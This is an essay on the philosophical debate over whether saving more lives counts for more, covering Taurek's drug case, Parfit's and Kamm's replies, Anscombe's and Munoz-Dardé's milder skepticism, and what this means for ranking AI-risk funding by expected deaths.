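# Should larger numbers of expected deaths count for more in setting AI risk priorities?

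## The rescue case and how expected deaths are counted

People who decide how to spend money on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare their options by the number of deaths each would prevent on average. Suppose a donor has only enough money for one of two things: an operation for a few patients who will certainly die without it, or research that slightly lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill a very large number of people. The research may prevent more deaths on average. Most people would count that strongly in favour of the research, and many would say it settles the matter. Numbers skeptics, however, hold that a group's larger size is not in itself a reason, or not a decisive reason, to save it instead of a smaller group facing the same harm.

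Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, bases an argument on a choice of this kind, between ten patients and a country of a hundred million people. Funders face less clear-cut versions of it. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a charity tied to the AI company OpenAI, expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in work that included curing diseases and "AI resilience", according to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* by its chair, Taylor (2026). The resilience programme includes independent testing of AI models and preparation for biological threats. Unlike the donor, the foundation can divide its money, and because its disease programme pays for research and shared data, nobody can name the patients it will save either. To find out whether the number alone matters, philosophers set these complications aside and consider a conflict case, a choice in which helping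 some people means not helping others.

### One drug, six people

Philippa Foot described the best-known conflict case in 1967, and Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) made it famous. Someone owns a small supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth each. The owner can save either David or the other five.

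Foot thought it was clear that the five should get the drug. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote a short reply the same year, confessing to "a curious disagreement" (Munoz-Dardé, 2005, *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*). Ten years later Taurek developed that unease into a full argument. In one version of his case, David is the owner's friend, and in another, David owns the drug himself. In the version closest to a public or charitable choice, all six are strangers to the owner, who has promised none of them anything and will be no better or worse off whoever lives.

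In that version Taurek would flip a coin, giving each of the six a one-in-two chance of being saved. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other, because he thinks a person's death is no greater a loss to that person when others die too. In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) points out that Taurek is reporting what he would do if equal concern for each person were his only motive. Many critics misread this as a rule that everyone must flip the coin.

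People who think the owner should save the five usually add "other things being equal", and Taurek gives examples of what that phrase excludes. David might be close to discovering a wonder drug, in which case his death would harm many others. He might have a contract for the dose, or the owner might be his doctor. Taurek accepts that a contract can create a duty; he denies only that the number of people does so by itself. A numbers skeptic can therefore still give AI catastrophe high priority for some other reason, such as a government's duty to protect its citizens.

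The other limit concerns waste. Suppose two strangers each need half of the drug and nobody else needs any. Saving both is better than saving one and throwing the rest away, because it is better for one person and worse for no one. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. Muñoz (2022) argues in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* that Taurek can and should accept this, and notes reports that he did so in conversation. A skeptic would therefore have no ground for refusing a safety measure that helped some people and left nobody worse off. The disagreement starts when the money spent on the measure could have helped someone else.

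### How much a skeptic denies

The strongest skeptical position is that the larger number gives no reason at all to choose the option that saves more people. Taurek holds this view. Faced with six strangers, he says he has "absolutely no reason" to prefer the five to David, or David to the five. A donor who agreed would treat the larger number of deaths prevented by the research as irrelevant to the decision.

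Munoz-Dardé defends a milder view, developed from Anscombe's reply, on which the larger number can give a reason without creating a duty. She distinguishes a conclusive reason, which establishes that a person must act in a certain way, from an intelligible reason, which makes sense of an action without requiring it. In a simple case with two people on one side and one on the other, she thinks a rescuer who saves the two because they are two acts on a perfectly good reason, but one who saves the single person for some other decent reason wrongs nobody. Saving the two because they are rich and the other is poor would be acting on a bad reason, and saving no one would wrong all three. She therefore rejects Taurek's claim that the numbers *should not* count.

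Munoz-Dardé admits that this freedom looks much less plausible when a billion people are on one side. She attributes that reaction to limits on what any one person can reasonably claim from scarce resources, and denies that the number of people itself explains it. Her explanation matters for AI, where the larger group may be everyone alive.

A skeptic can also deny that saving more people is a better outcome. This claim is about how good or bad the results are, not directly about what anyone must do. Taurek makes it too. He will not call five deaths "a worse thing" than one until somebody tells him for whom, or for what purpose, they are worse. Muñoz (2022) asks what value would have to be like for this to be true. More happy years in one life are better for the person who lives them. But on Taurek's view, more good is not necessarily better when it is divided among different people and one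 person must lose for another to gain.

The denials are independent of each other. A person can believe that five deaths are worse than one and still deny that anyone must prevent the five, since people commonly think they may do less than the best. A person can also decline to rank the two outcomes and yet think the owner owes it to the five, as a matter of fairness, to save them. "Which outcome is better?" and "What ought one to do?" therefore need separate answers. Curran makes this point against arguments for working on the far future, since proving that a project would do the most good does not prove that anyone is obliged to fund it. Likewise, even a perfectly accurate spreadsheet showing that AI research prevents more deaths than surgery would not by itself establish that a donor has a duty to fund the research.

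### Equal harms and unequal harms

Everyone in the drug case faces the same loss. Many famous cases in this literature instead set a large number of small harms against one large harm. In Curran's example, a driverless train is heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can pull a lever to stop the train, which will save the man but make all the passengers somewhat late. It seems wrong to let the man die to spare any number of passengers this delay, even if we stipulate that nobody's lateness leads to anything worse.

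There are two ways to explain that verdict, one about outcomes and one about duties. The first is that no number of late arrivals adds up to something worse than a death. The second is that a large enough number would be worse overall, but the bystander still may not act on the sum. Both are ways of resisting aggregation, which means adding up harms or benefits to different people and letting the sum help decide what is better or right.

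Intuitions about unequal harms vary from case to case, though. Munoz-Dardé compares two cases. In the first, taken from T. M. Scanlon, a man called Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving very painful electric shocks, and his rescuers cannot free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people would interrupt it, even with a hundred million viewers. In the second, a disease kills one teenager in every hundred million, and society could find a cure by moving all the money now spent on education, the arts and the humanities into medical research. Few people would move the money. The ratio of people is about the same in both cases, but most people favor the one person in the first and the many in the second, perhaps because losing an education is a far greater loss than missing part of a football match.

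Taurek treats small and equal harms alike and argues from headaches to deaths. But a person can refuse to add up late arrivals against a life and still think that five lives outweigh one. Some theories, which Curran calls partially aggregative, allow adding only when the smaller harm is serious enough compared with the larger. On these theories, ten people facing quadriplegia could together outweigh one person facing death.

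This section covers choices between preventing some deaths and preventing others. The donor's choice is one of these, since the patients and the victims of a catastrophe would all lose their lives. Unlike in the drug case, the patients' deaths are certain and the others are only possible. Philosophers disagree about whether a very small chance of death is a small harm or a full-sized harm that will probably not happen, and the answer matters a good deal when the chances are tiny and many people are at risk.

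### What the formula measures

Expected deaths are the number of people who would die if an event happened, multiplied by the probability that it happens:

expected deaths = probability of the event × number who would die if it happened

When several events are possible, the total is the sum of the expected deaths from each. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of an operation with a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of another kind of accident that kills one. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07.

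Mathematicians have calculated expectations of this sort since the 17th century, but the use of "risk" for the result is much more recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 American report on nuclear power, and describes it as now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. When analysts in those fields say that one risk is greater than another, they may mean only that it has more expected deaths.

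One values a safety measure by multiplying the reduction in an accident's probability by the number of people the accident would kill. If an accident would kill 20,000 people and research lowers its probability from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the research prevents 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 expected deaths. By this count, the research is worth more than an operation that saves ten patients for the same money. But the research has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 20,000 people and a very large chance of saving no one, so there is no outcome in which it saves twenty.

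A numbers skeptic can accept the arithmetic of expected deaths, including every probability in it, and still object to using the result as a guide to choice. The skeptic objects most to multiplying by the number of people, because this treats many separate losses as one large quantity.

The probabilities themselves also deserve suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that engineers can treat the failure rate of a familiar component as known because they have long, well-documented experience with it, but for a new type of component they have only experts' estimates, which need constant revision. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so its probability is also only an estimate. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the number of expected deaths will be too.

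### Three totals under one name

Advocates and critics of AI safety work both speak of "lives at stake", but the phrase covers very different kinds of totals. One is the number of identifiable people who will certainly die without help, like the patients in the donor's choice. Another is the expected number of people a catastrophe would kill. These people face only some probability of death, and the expected number is an average over the possible outcomes. It can include people not yet born, as long as they would be alive when the disaster came. Someone born in 2060 and killed in 2090 loses a life just as a patient does.

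The rest of the total consists of people who might have lived in later generations but would never be born if humanity died out. They would not die, because they would never have lived.

In *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is like saving 8 billion lives (the people alive today), 80 billion (those who will be alive over the next ten generations) or 625 quadrillion (one estimate of how many people could ever be born). Suppose a project lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. If only people alive today are counted, it prevents 8,000 expected deaths. If everyone who could ever be born is included, it counts as saving 625 billion lives, about 78 million times as many, and nearly all of the difference comes from people who would otherwise never exist.

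So an argument that moves from one total to another is no longer about the same thing. Comparing the patients with people who may die requires a view about chances as well as numbers. Including people who would never be born also requires deciding whether never existing is a loss to anyone, or whether a smaller future is worse even if it is worse for no one in particular.

### Four answers to the rescue case

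Numbers skeptics such as Taurek and Munoz-Dardé hold that the owner of the drug may save David and let the five die. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied to Taurek that because each person's survival has equal weight, the survival of more people has more weight. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon defend a duty to save the five without adding lives together. They argue that David's claim to be helped balances the claim of one of the five, and the presence of the other four decides the choice in favor of the five. Defenders of lotteries would either flip a coin to give both groups an equal chance of rescue or roll a die to give each group a chance in proportion to its size.

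## The case that numbers do not count

*What Would Taurek Do?* (Doggett 2014) reports that Taurek told Frances Kamm he came to the question when he had to deal with a conflict among his own children, each of whom he was deeply attached to. The story explains much about his 1977 paper. Taurek reasons throughout as someone who cares about particular people, one at a time, and whose concern does not grow with the size of the group. Later skeptics kept all or part of his conclusion but often gave different reasons for it.

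### Worse for whom?

Most people who would save the five reason that five deaths are a worse outcome than one, and that someone who can prevent only one of two bad things should prevent the worse one. Taurek invites his readers to imagine making this argument to David, in the version of the case where David owns the drug. David might well ask "Worse for whom?" on hearing that his own death would be very bad but the deaths of five strangers far worse.

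If David dies, that is worse for him, and if the five die, that is worse for each of them. The five cannot strengthen their case by speaking together, because each of them stands to lose exactly what David does. Taurek imagines one of them pleading that one stranger's future happiness would not be worth David's life, but that the happiness of five strangers added together surely would be. He finds this reasoning outrageous, and thinks it would be just as absurd to appeal to the "intrinsic value" of five human beings instead of their happiness.

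Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, extends this argument to grieving relatives, in reply to the suspicion that it works only because the dead have no point of view. Suppose that each person who dies leaves ten grieving relatives, so that fifty people will mourn if the five die and ten will mourn if David does. The mourners are alive and suffering, but each of them suffers only one person's grief.

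Taurek argues the same way about pain. If you could spare a stranger a minor pain by volunteering for a much worse one, he thinks it would be cowardly of the stranger to ask you to. If a crowd of strangers each faced a minor pain, none of them could give you a better reason than the first stranger had, so Taurek concludes that the crowd has no good reason to give you either. He suspects that people who disagree react to fifty people in pain as they would to one person whose pain was fifty times as intense.

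Parfit replied that pains do add up. Taurek's answer appeared only in 2021, in *Principles and Persons*, a collection of essays on Parfit's legacy. He suspects "a metaphysical fiction" and describes pain and suffering as magnitudes that "cannot be added or summed across individuals". This claim is stronger than his case requires and harder to defend. A clinic that records 300 days of migraine among its patients in one month and 150 in the next has measured a real decrease. Taurek also accepts sums within a single life, where three days of migraine are worse than one for the person who has them. He would do better to say that a total across several people exists but has no moral weight, because nobody experiences it. But that is a moral claim, which a utilitarian will reject.

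Skeptics can add up losses within a single life, so they have some room to compare people by how much each would lose. Sušnik (2026), in *Counting Years of Life*, suggests that considering how many years a person can expect to live would preserve the spirit of Taurek's argument and avoid its most counterintuitive results.

Many people will reply that five deaths are simply worse than one, even if they are not worse *for* anyone in particular. Taurek admits that he cannot give a satisfactory account of what such judgments mean. But he thinks that anyone who calls one outcome worse in itself must also think that everyone ought to prefer the other. David would then have a moral failing if he preferred the outcome in which he lives and the five die. Taurek sees no such failing, so he rejects the judgment that the five deaths are worse. His opponents can instead deny that everyone ought to prefer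 the better outcome. For example, a man who gets a job can admit that the better candidate lost and still be glad he got it, without having a moral failing.

### People and objects

Taurek does count objects. If a fire threatened six objects he valued equally, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. He thinks people who would count lives treat human beings the same way.

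Taurek illustrates the difference with Michelangelo's *Pietà*. He would care if the statue lost an arm, but not for the statue's sake, whereas he cares about a person losing an arm because that person will miss it. He cares about "the loss to the individual", not the loss *of* the individual. He says that people considered merely as intact objects would mean very little to him, since they are nearly as common as toadstools.

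*Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Pittsburgh, turns this into a dilemma. Anyone who saves the five out of benevolence, because their deaths would be worse, assumes that five deaths are worse than one and that a benevolent person tries to prevent whatever is worse. If "worse" means that the world loses more valuable things, the first assumption is true but the second is false, since rescuing paintings from a museum is not benevolence. If "worse" means worse for the person one is benevolently trying to help, the second is true but the first is false, because no single person loses more when five die than when one does.

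Muñoz (2022) thinks the underlying idea is that lives are not interchangeable. Two five-dollar bills can replace a ten-dollar bill with nothing lost. Careers in the arts and journalism may be equally rewarding, but someone who chooses one gives up something the other does not offer. Saving Betty instead of Aaron is like choosing a career. The outcomes may be equally good, but a rescuer can still have a reason to save Aaron for his own sake.

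This helps explain why a rescuer should care about each person, but it does not yet show that caring about each of five people gives the rescuer no more reason to act than caring about one. Kieran Setiya, whom Muñoz (2024) describes as sympathetic to Taurek, holds that a stranger who gave everyone's interests equal weight would save the larger number, because more needs would then be met. Someone who empathizes with all six fears for five people on one side and one on the other, and does not have to treat any of them as an object to do so.

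### From David's permission to the owner's

Taurek's third argument starts from the judgment, which most people share, that David may take the drug himself if it belongs to him. None of the five has a right to it, and Taurek adds that they would be murderers if they attacked David and took it.

Taurek then supposes that someone else owns the drug. He thinks that if David may save himself, an owner with no special obligations to the others may save him too. As Doggett spells out the argument, David may save himself because he may take an interest in his own survival. A stranger may take the same interest in David's survival and may therefore save him. *Taurek's Three Arguments* reaches the same conclusion with a case involving a helper. David may do with a helper what he may do alone, and if the two may do it together, the helper may do it alone.

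Taurek also argues against people who think the five normally come first but would let the owner save David if the owner knows and likes him. He asks how mere liking could cancel a real duty. If the five had signed a contract for the drug, the owner's fondness for David would not release him from it. Nor would fondness allow an army doctor to give the last of the army's supply to a foreign friend instead of five American soldiers. If fondness is enough to defeat the supposed duty to the five, Taurek concludes, that duty must be "feeble indeed". In his view, either it is wrong to save David, or there was no duty to save the five in the first place.

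The argument is hardest to defend in a case with one person on each side. Suppose B can save either his own arm or C's life. Many people think that B may keep his arm. If he may, Taurek's principle implies that a stranger may also save B's arm and let C die, which most people find appalling. Taurek accepts this implication. He suspects that those who object more than half believe B ought to give up his arm, but hesitate to demand it because they doubt they could do it themselves. On his account, they feel no such hesitation about a stranger, whose own arm is not at stake. He would save C if the gap between the losses were wide enough, but he is inclined to think that B should then do the same.

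This diagnosis may be right about some people, but someone can think that B and the stranger are in different positions without having a bad conscience. Parfit replied that people may give extra weight to their own interests, a permission that a stranger does not automatically share. The arm case also shows that Taurek assumes a sweeping view about partiality, which allows a stranger to prefer an arm to a life. Someone could reject that view for reasons that have nothing to do with numbers, so the argument gives people who do not already hold it little reason to accept its conclusion.

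### Equal concern and the coin

When all six are strangers, the owner cannot choose based on personal liking. Taurek would flip a coin, because giving each person the same chance seems to him the best way to express equal concern.

Doggett collects evidence that Taurek is reporting what he would do, not stating a rule. Taurek asks what one should do and then writes, "First, let me suggest what I would do". Elsewhere he carefully separates what he would do from what he must do. His other arguments also suggest that there is no duty to flip a coin, since an owner who saves David out of fondness gives the others no chance. Doggett compares the coin flip to a parent's use of eeny-meeny-miny-moe to settle a quarrel between children. The parent does nothing wrong, even though the method is not a fair lottery, but picking the smartest child would be wrong. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism,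 Equal Chances and Pluralism*, also find that Taurek argues for something weaker than a strict rule of equal chances. An objection to coin flips therefore does not by itself count against his main conclusion, that the owner may save either group.

But Taurek does hold that a policy of heading for the larger group fails to show equal concern. He compares it to giving priority to medical researchers, powerful managers and people with IQs over 120. Muñoz (2024) tests the comparison with voting rules. Counting lives resembles majority rule, under which the option that more people prefer wins. Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if everybody prefers it, since a single person's opposing interest is enough to prevent a duty to save the many. Both rules are anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap preferences, so neither counting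 lives nor Taurek's view gives anyone special standing.

Taurek's comparison fails because priority by IQ, unlike counting, makes the outcome depend on *who* is in which group. Taurek needs a further premise, that showing equal concern means benefiting everyone to the same extent, and his opponents have no reason to accept it. Muñoz is also unpersuaded by the opposite argument, that equality requires counting. He thinks each person can count for one under either theory.

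Lang and Lawlor think that Taurek's own case for equal chances should make him more open to counting people. They agree that nobody undergoes the sum of five deaths, but nobody undergoes the fairness of a coin toss among six people either. Only someone who considers all six together can see that fairness, and if Taurek can take that view to compare their chances, it is unclear why he can't also take it to count them. He can reasonably reply that he can see that the six have equal chances by comparing them, without adding anything up.

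### Anscombe's question

Otsuka calls this family of views "numbers skepticism" and notes that Anscombe and Taurek both reject a duty to save the greater number. Anscombe denies less than Taurek does, and her argument does not rely on his doubts about whether five deaths are worse than one.

Anscombe's 1967 note "Who is Wronged?", which Munoz-Dardé quotes at length, is about complaints. If a doctor has the drug and gives it to nobody, all the patients can reproach the doctor, because the drug was there to meet human need and did not meet it. If the doctor instead gives it all to one patient who needs it, can one of the other five say, "You owed it to me"? Anscombe argues that if one of them can, every patient can, including the one who would have died if the doctor had chosen the five. The doctor would then wrong somebody whatever happened. In her view, each patient can claim only that the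 drug should go to him "rather than be wasted", and the doctor did not waste it. Anscombe concludes that the doctor has wronged nobody.

She still accepts that a doctor who saves the five because there are more of them acts for a perfectly intelligible reason. People who act for a good reason do not usually need a further reason for doing that rather than something else, and she sees no need for one here.

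Munoz-Dardé builds her milder skepticism on this. She points out that a duty to save is not the same as a duty to save *you*, so the doctor can justify the choice to all six patients while helping only some of them. She also resists treating reasons as weights on a scale. In her view, each side has the same conclusive reason, the human need for rescue, and repeating it does not make it more conclusive. She does not want to replace the duty to save the larger group with a duty to flip a coin either, since the doctor would then have to save whoever won the toss.

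Her opponents will say that an extra reason on one side, with nothing to offset it on the other, must settle the choice. Munoz-Dardé answers that this assumes people must always do what they have most reason to do. Someone who feels drawn to a peach but doesn't eat it is not obviously irrational, even if nothing counted against eating it. But the peach is a poor comparison for a life, because anyone may ignore a mild appetite, whereas on Anscombe's own account a doctor who ignores a patient's need and lets the drug go to waste wrongs that patient. Need can clearly oblige the doctor to act, and the remaining dispute is over how it does so when other people's needs compete with it. Kamm and Scanlon address this question with their tie-breaking argument, made on behalf of the extra person whose presence would otherwise make no difference.

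Larger groups make the view harder to defend. Munoz-Dardé imagines a landslide that traps one miner in one cave and a hundred in another, with time to reach only one cave. It seems irresponsible to go to the one. She thinks this is because rescues can fail or only partly succeed, so heading for the hundred gives the rescuers the best chance of meeting at least some claims. With 41 miners in one cave and 60 in the other, she thinks the rescuers would more naturally justify their choice by how easy each cave was to reach than by how many miners were in it.

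This is a fair account of real mines, but the inclination to save the hundred does not seem to weaken much if the rescuers are certain to succeed in whichever cave they choose. Munoz-Dardé doubts that anyone can set these background worries aside when thinking about such cases. If she is right, our reactions to the simplified choice between two people and one are suspect for the same reason, yet she calls artificial cases of that sort the only real test of whether numbers matter in themselves.

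### The separateness of persons

Many of these arguments rest on an idea that political philosophers were using against utilitarianism in the same decade. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls observed that a person can sensibly accept a loss now for a greater gain later, because the same person will enjoy the gain. Utilitarians, he argued, extend this way of choosing to a whole society, as if everyone's gains and losses fell within one life, and so fail to take seriously "the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, but a society is made up of separate people, each with one life to lead, so there is no larger person who benefits when some suffer for others.

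Rawls worried that utilitarians might justify taking away a few people's liberty for the sake of a greater good shared by many, and Nozick wanted to rule out using one person as a means to benefit others. Neither objection applies to a doctor who gives the drug to the five instead of David, so neither shows that counting lives is always a mistake. The doctor takes nothing that belongs to David and does not use him, since the five would survive just as well if he had never existed.

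Whether the idea applies to the drug case depends on how one states it. Suppose it means that nobody may be left with a loss unless something makes up for it. Then both rescues are wrong, because nothing makes up for the deaths of those who aren't saved, whether that is David or the five. It would even be wrong to save one stranger's life if another stranger lost a finger as a result and got nothing in return, which hardly anyone believes.

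On a more modest version of the view, many much smaller losses to others cannot outweigh a great loss to one person. This fits common judgments about headaches and late trains. But it still allows saving the five, because each of them stands to lose as much as David does.

Munoz-Dardé discusses opponents who take the modest version, which holds that concern for individuals limits adding up losses when many small ones would outweigh one person's serious loss, but that numbers may decide the matter when the losses are equal. She objects that these opponents first assume an impersonal value that grows with the number of people, and then limit it wherever it gives ugly results. She would question that value from the start. Even if it exists, she adds, it may make saving the many only permissible, not required.

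These are good questions for someone who counts lives, but they do not show that the impersonal value is an illusion. People who already refuse to add up losses across people can cite the separateness of persons as their reason. Others can accept that persons are separate and still save the five, as long as they do not claim that the survivors make up for David's death.

### What skeptics accept

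Skeptics still think that a rescuer can act wrongly. Anscombe holds that a doctor who lets the drug go to waste wrongs every patient. Muñoz (2024) takes Taurek to agree that one must save someone when doing so requires little sacrifice. In his first footnote, however, Taurek only sets aside the option of helping nobody, without arguing that it is wrong.

Skeptics can also accept Pareto improvements, such as saving David and the five instead of only the five when there is enough of the drug for everyone. Muñoz (2022) shows that Taurek can accept this without relying on the fact that six survivors are more than five. The only relevant difference between the outcomes is whether David lives, so anyone who cares about David has a reason to prefer the one in which he does.

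This concession leads to a problem, which Muñoz illustrates with three patients. Aaron and Alex each need half of the drug, and Betty needs all of it. On Taurek's view, saving Aaron alone is no better or worse than saving Betty, and saving Betty is no better or worse than saving both Aaron and Alex. It would seem to follow that saving Aaron alone is as good as saving both men. But saving both is better, because Alex also lives and nobody loses anything. In the same footnote, Taurek credits Robert Schwartz with raising a similar case, in which one option helps A, another helps A and B, and a third helps only C. Taurek leaves it for another occasion.

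The trouble comes from the claim that more deaths are no worse when different people would die. Weyma Lübbe discussed this claim in *Taurek's no worse claim* (2008), and according to Moreno she later defended a rigorous refusal to aggregate in a book-length study. Muñoz reports that she solves the problem by denying that saving Aaron alone is as good as saving Betty. A rescuer who saves only Aaron leaves half the drug unused while Alex dies, whereas a rescuer who saves Betty uses all of it. The resulting ranking is consistent, with saving Aaron and Alex first, saving Betty second and saving Aaron alone last.

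Muñoz objects that Lübbe's reasoning leads to an odd result. Suppose a hundred patients each need a hundredth of the drug and Betty needs all of it. By Lübbe's reasoning, saving ninety-nine of the hundred and wasting the last dose is worse than saving only Betty, although it leaves two people dead instead of a hundred. Muñoz says he finds this odd without counting numbers. He also applies Taurek's question to the proposal, asking for whom a needless death is worse than an unavoidable one. It is no worse for Alex, who loses her life either way.

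The objection he considers most important would stand even if Lübbe could answer the other two. Suppose three patients need a third of the drug each and two others need half each. The rescuer could save one patient from the first group, two from the first group, or one from the second. Each option needlessly lets someone die, so on Taurek's view, waste gives no reason to prefer one over another, and the original inconsistency returns.

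Muñoz concludes that Taurek has to give up transitivity, the principle that if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Many philosophers would regard that as fatal to Taurek's view. Muñoz does not, because he thinks Taurek can measure value separately for each person. If only Aaron and Betty are in danger, saving Aaron scores (1, 0) and saving Betty scores (0, 1). One outcome is better than another only when it is higher in at least one place and lower in none, so neither rescue is better. If the choice is between saving five people and saving David, with David's score in the sixth place, saving the five scores (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and saving David scores (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so again neither is better. To conclude that five deaths are worse than one, we would have to add up the first five places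 and compare the total with the sixth, and this conception of value gives us no justification for doing that.

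## The case that more deaths are worse

The usual case for saving the five is that five people together lose more than one person does. Parfit defends this claim in *Innumerate Ethics*. He writes out the premises behind each of Taurek's arguments and asks whether anyone finds them more believable than the judgment Taurek wants to overturn, rather than trying to prove the claim from scratch.

### An answer to David

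Parfit finds the following argument in Taurek. Special obligations aside, the only moral reason to prevent an outcome is that it would be worse than the alternative. Five deaths would not be worse than David's, so nobody has a moral reason to save the five instead of David. Taurek sometimes supports the second premise by suggesting that an outcome can be worse for somebody but never simply worse. Parfit points out that this suggestion, combined with the first premise, would leave no moral reason to prevent anything, even a disaster that was worse for everyone.

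Taurek can reject the first step, because he can have a reason to save a drowning person for that person's own sake without ranking outcomes. But he would then have to show that five such reasons together are no stronger than one, and asking "Worse for whom?" does not show that.

Taurek also supports the second step by arguing that it would not be a moral failing for David to prefer to live. Parfit agrees, and explains this by how much David would have to sacrifice for the better outcome. Taurek gives no argument against this explanation.

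*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) offers a more direct reply to David. Even if none of the five loses more than he would, more people suffer that loss, and it is hard to see why the additional people's losses should count for nothing. On this reply, the five deaths are worse because they are bad for more people. Taurek accepts that more people suffer the loss but denies that this matters.

Frances Kamm tries to argue from things Taurek accepts to the conclusion he rejects. Pomona College's *Yes Numbers Count* (2019), a set of class notes, lays out her reasoning, which begins with headaches. If Jim has a headache and then Joe gets one too, things have become worse, although Jim feels no more pain than before. If Jim's headache instead stops just as Joe's begins, things are as bad as they were, although they are now worse for Joe and better for Jim. She then turns to deaths:

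1. It is worse if B and C die than if B alone dies.
2. It is equally bad if A dies or if B dies.
3. So it is worse if B and C die than if A alone dies.

Taurek accepts the first premise, since C's death is worse for C and better for no one, so he has to reject the second. He can say that A's death is neither better nor worse than B's without calling them equally bad in the sense that would let us substitute one for the other in a calculation. Muñoz agrees that the argument depends on treating equal lives as interchangeable, and thinks Taurek can safely refuse to do so. The refusal is consistent, but it is awkward in the case of two strangers with the same prospects, whose deaths most people would readily call equally bad.

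### Whose arm it is

Parfit answers the argument from David's permission by saying that people may give extra weight to their own interests. To show how unusual Taurek's position is, he sets out three claims about choosing between a stranger's life and somebody else's arm. First, someone who can save either without losing anything ought to save the life. Second, nobody has to give up their own arm to save a stranger's life. Third, what a person ought to do cannot depend on whether the arm is their own. These claims cannot all be true. Stern utilitarians reject the second, most other people reject the third, and Taurek rejects the first. Parfit can think of nobody else who does, and he notes that Taurek never discusses whether a permission might belong only to the person who would bear the loss.

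Parfit then splits the case in which David is the owner's friend into two. If the owner merely likes David, Parfit is ready to agree that liking is too weak to cancel a real duty, but he expects most people to conclude that the owner must therefore save the five. If the owner loves David, David's death would be a terrible loss to the owner too, and the owner may not have to make so large a sacrifice to save strangers. Contracts and military duties may require such a sacrifice, which is why Taurek's army doctor has to treat the soldiers.

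Taurek could object that this gets the owner's motive wrong, because someone who saves a person she loves is thinking of him and hardly at all of the grief she will avoid. That seems true, but it does not help his argument. If the permission comes from love, only people who love David have it, and the owner in the original case is a stranger.

### Sums that nobody feels

Taurek says he cannot understand adding up different people's pains, and Parfit asks why. Someone might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse to go through than one migraine. She is comparing sums of suffering, and Taurek doesn't object to that. If fifty people instead have one headache each, and each headache is about as bad, there is about as much suffering, and "sum" means the same thing in both cases. Taurek could reject this argument if he thought that nobody can compare one person's pain with another's, but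 he makes such comparisons himself.

Parfit suspects a confusion that he also finds in C. S. Lewis. Lewis argued that if two people have equally bad toothaches, no one suffers twice the pain, and he concluded that a million more sufferers would add no more pain. Parfit replies that other people's suffering adds to the total, just as suffering at other times does. He asks why a sum of suffering must be felt by one person but need not be felt at one moment. If both were required, the most suffering there could ever be would be what one person can feel in an instant, and nobody would mind it if the instant were short enough.

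Taurek can fairly answer that yesterday's headache and today's happen to the same woman, and anyone who cares about her cares about both. This explains why pains within one life add up, but it doesn't show that pains in different lives don't. To show that, Taurek needs the moral claim that harm to one person is just as bad as equal harm to each of any number of people. Parfit thinks this is Taurek's real view, and knows of no one else except Lewis who shares it. The main objection to it is what it implies about particular cases.

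### "Each counts for one"

Saving the larger group does not favor anyone in the way that giving priority to people with high IQs would. Parfit goes further and argues that equality is the reason to save the larger group, because if each person counts equally, more people count for more.

Parfit's argument relies on the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 > 1. Treating people as equals explains why each person counts as 1, but not why we should add the 1s together. Taurek can accept the equal weights and refuse to add them, which is why Muñoz denies that Parfit's conclusion follows from equality alone.

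Jonathan Glover, replying to Anscombe, thought refusing to count lives made no arithmetical sense. If the tide is about to drown one person on a rock, a rescuer must save her, so one life counts for more than none. If two people are on that rock and one is on another, the skeptic gives both rocks the same chance, so the second person on the first rock seems to count for nothing. One reply in Pomona College's notes is that Taurek may be treating people as having infinite value, since two infinite values are no greater than one. But then saving David along with the five would be no better than saving only the five, and Taurek needs it to be better. He should instead say that the second person's life always counts but never makes up for the loss of someone else's.

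### One crash or ten thousand

Some people accept flipping a coin to decide whether to save five people or one. This is harder to accept with larger groups, though Taurek would still flip if there were fifty people on one side. Moreno, who defends a strict refusal to add deaths together, raises the objection with much larger numbers. She asks whether anyone can believe that 10,000 car accidents, each killing one person, are no worse than one such accident, or that a natural disaster killing billions is no worse than an event with one victim.

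Comparing ten thousand separate fatal car crashes with one is a better test of whether the number of deaths matters than considering a disaster that kills billions. Such a disaster would also wreck hospitals and food supplies, so a skeptic could call it worse for reasons other than the number of deaths. Ten thousand separate crashes harm each victim in the same way one crash does, so if they are worse, it is because more people die.

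Moreno has three replies to skeptics. First, they can agree that saving additional people from a catastrophe is better when it does not conflict with saving anyone else. Second, people who do not yet know where they will be when disaster strikes may all agree to a rule of helping the larger group. Third, catastrophes often harm each victim severely, which gives each a strong claim to help, whereas an event that slightly bothers millions of people hardly seems catastrophic.

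She admits that large catastrophes may still pose a challenge, and the car accidents show how much of that challenge remains. If a rescuer can prevent either the ten thousand crashes or the one, somebody dies either way, so the first reply does not apply. Everyone at risk would lose their life, so no one has a stronger claim than anyone else. Only the prior agreement could help, and it doesn't if nobody made one and everyone now knows which group they are in. A strict skeptic then has to say that ten thousand deaths are no worse than one. Moreno thinks the theory is still defensible, but this conclusion counts heavily against it.

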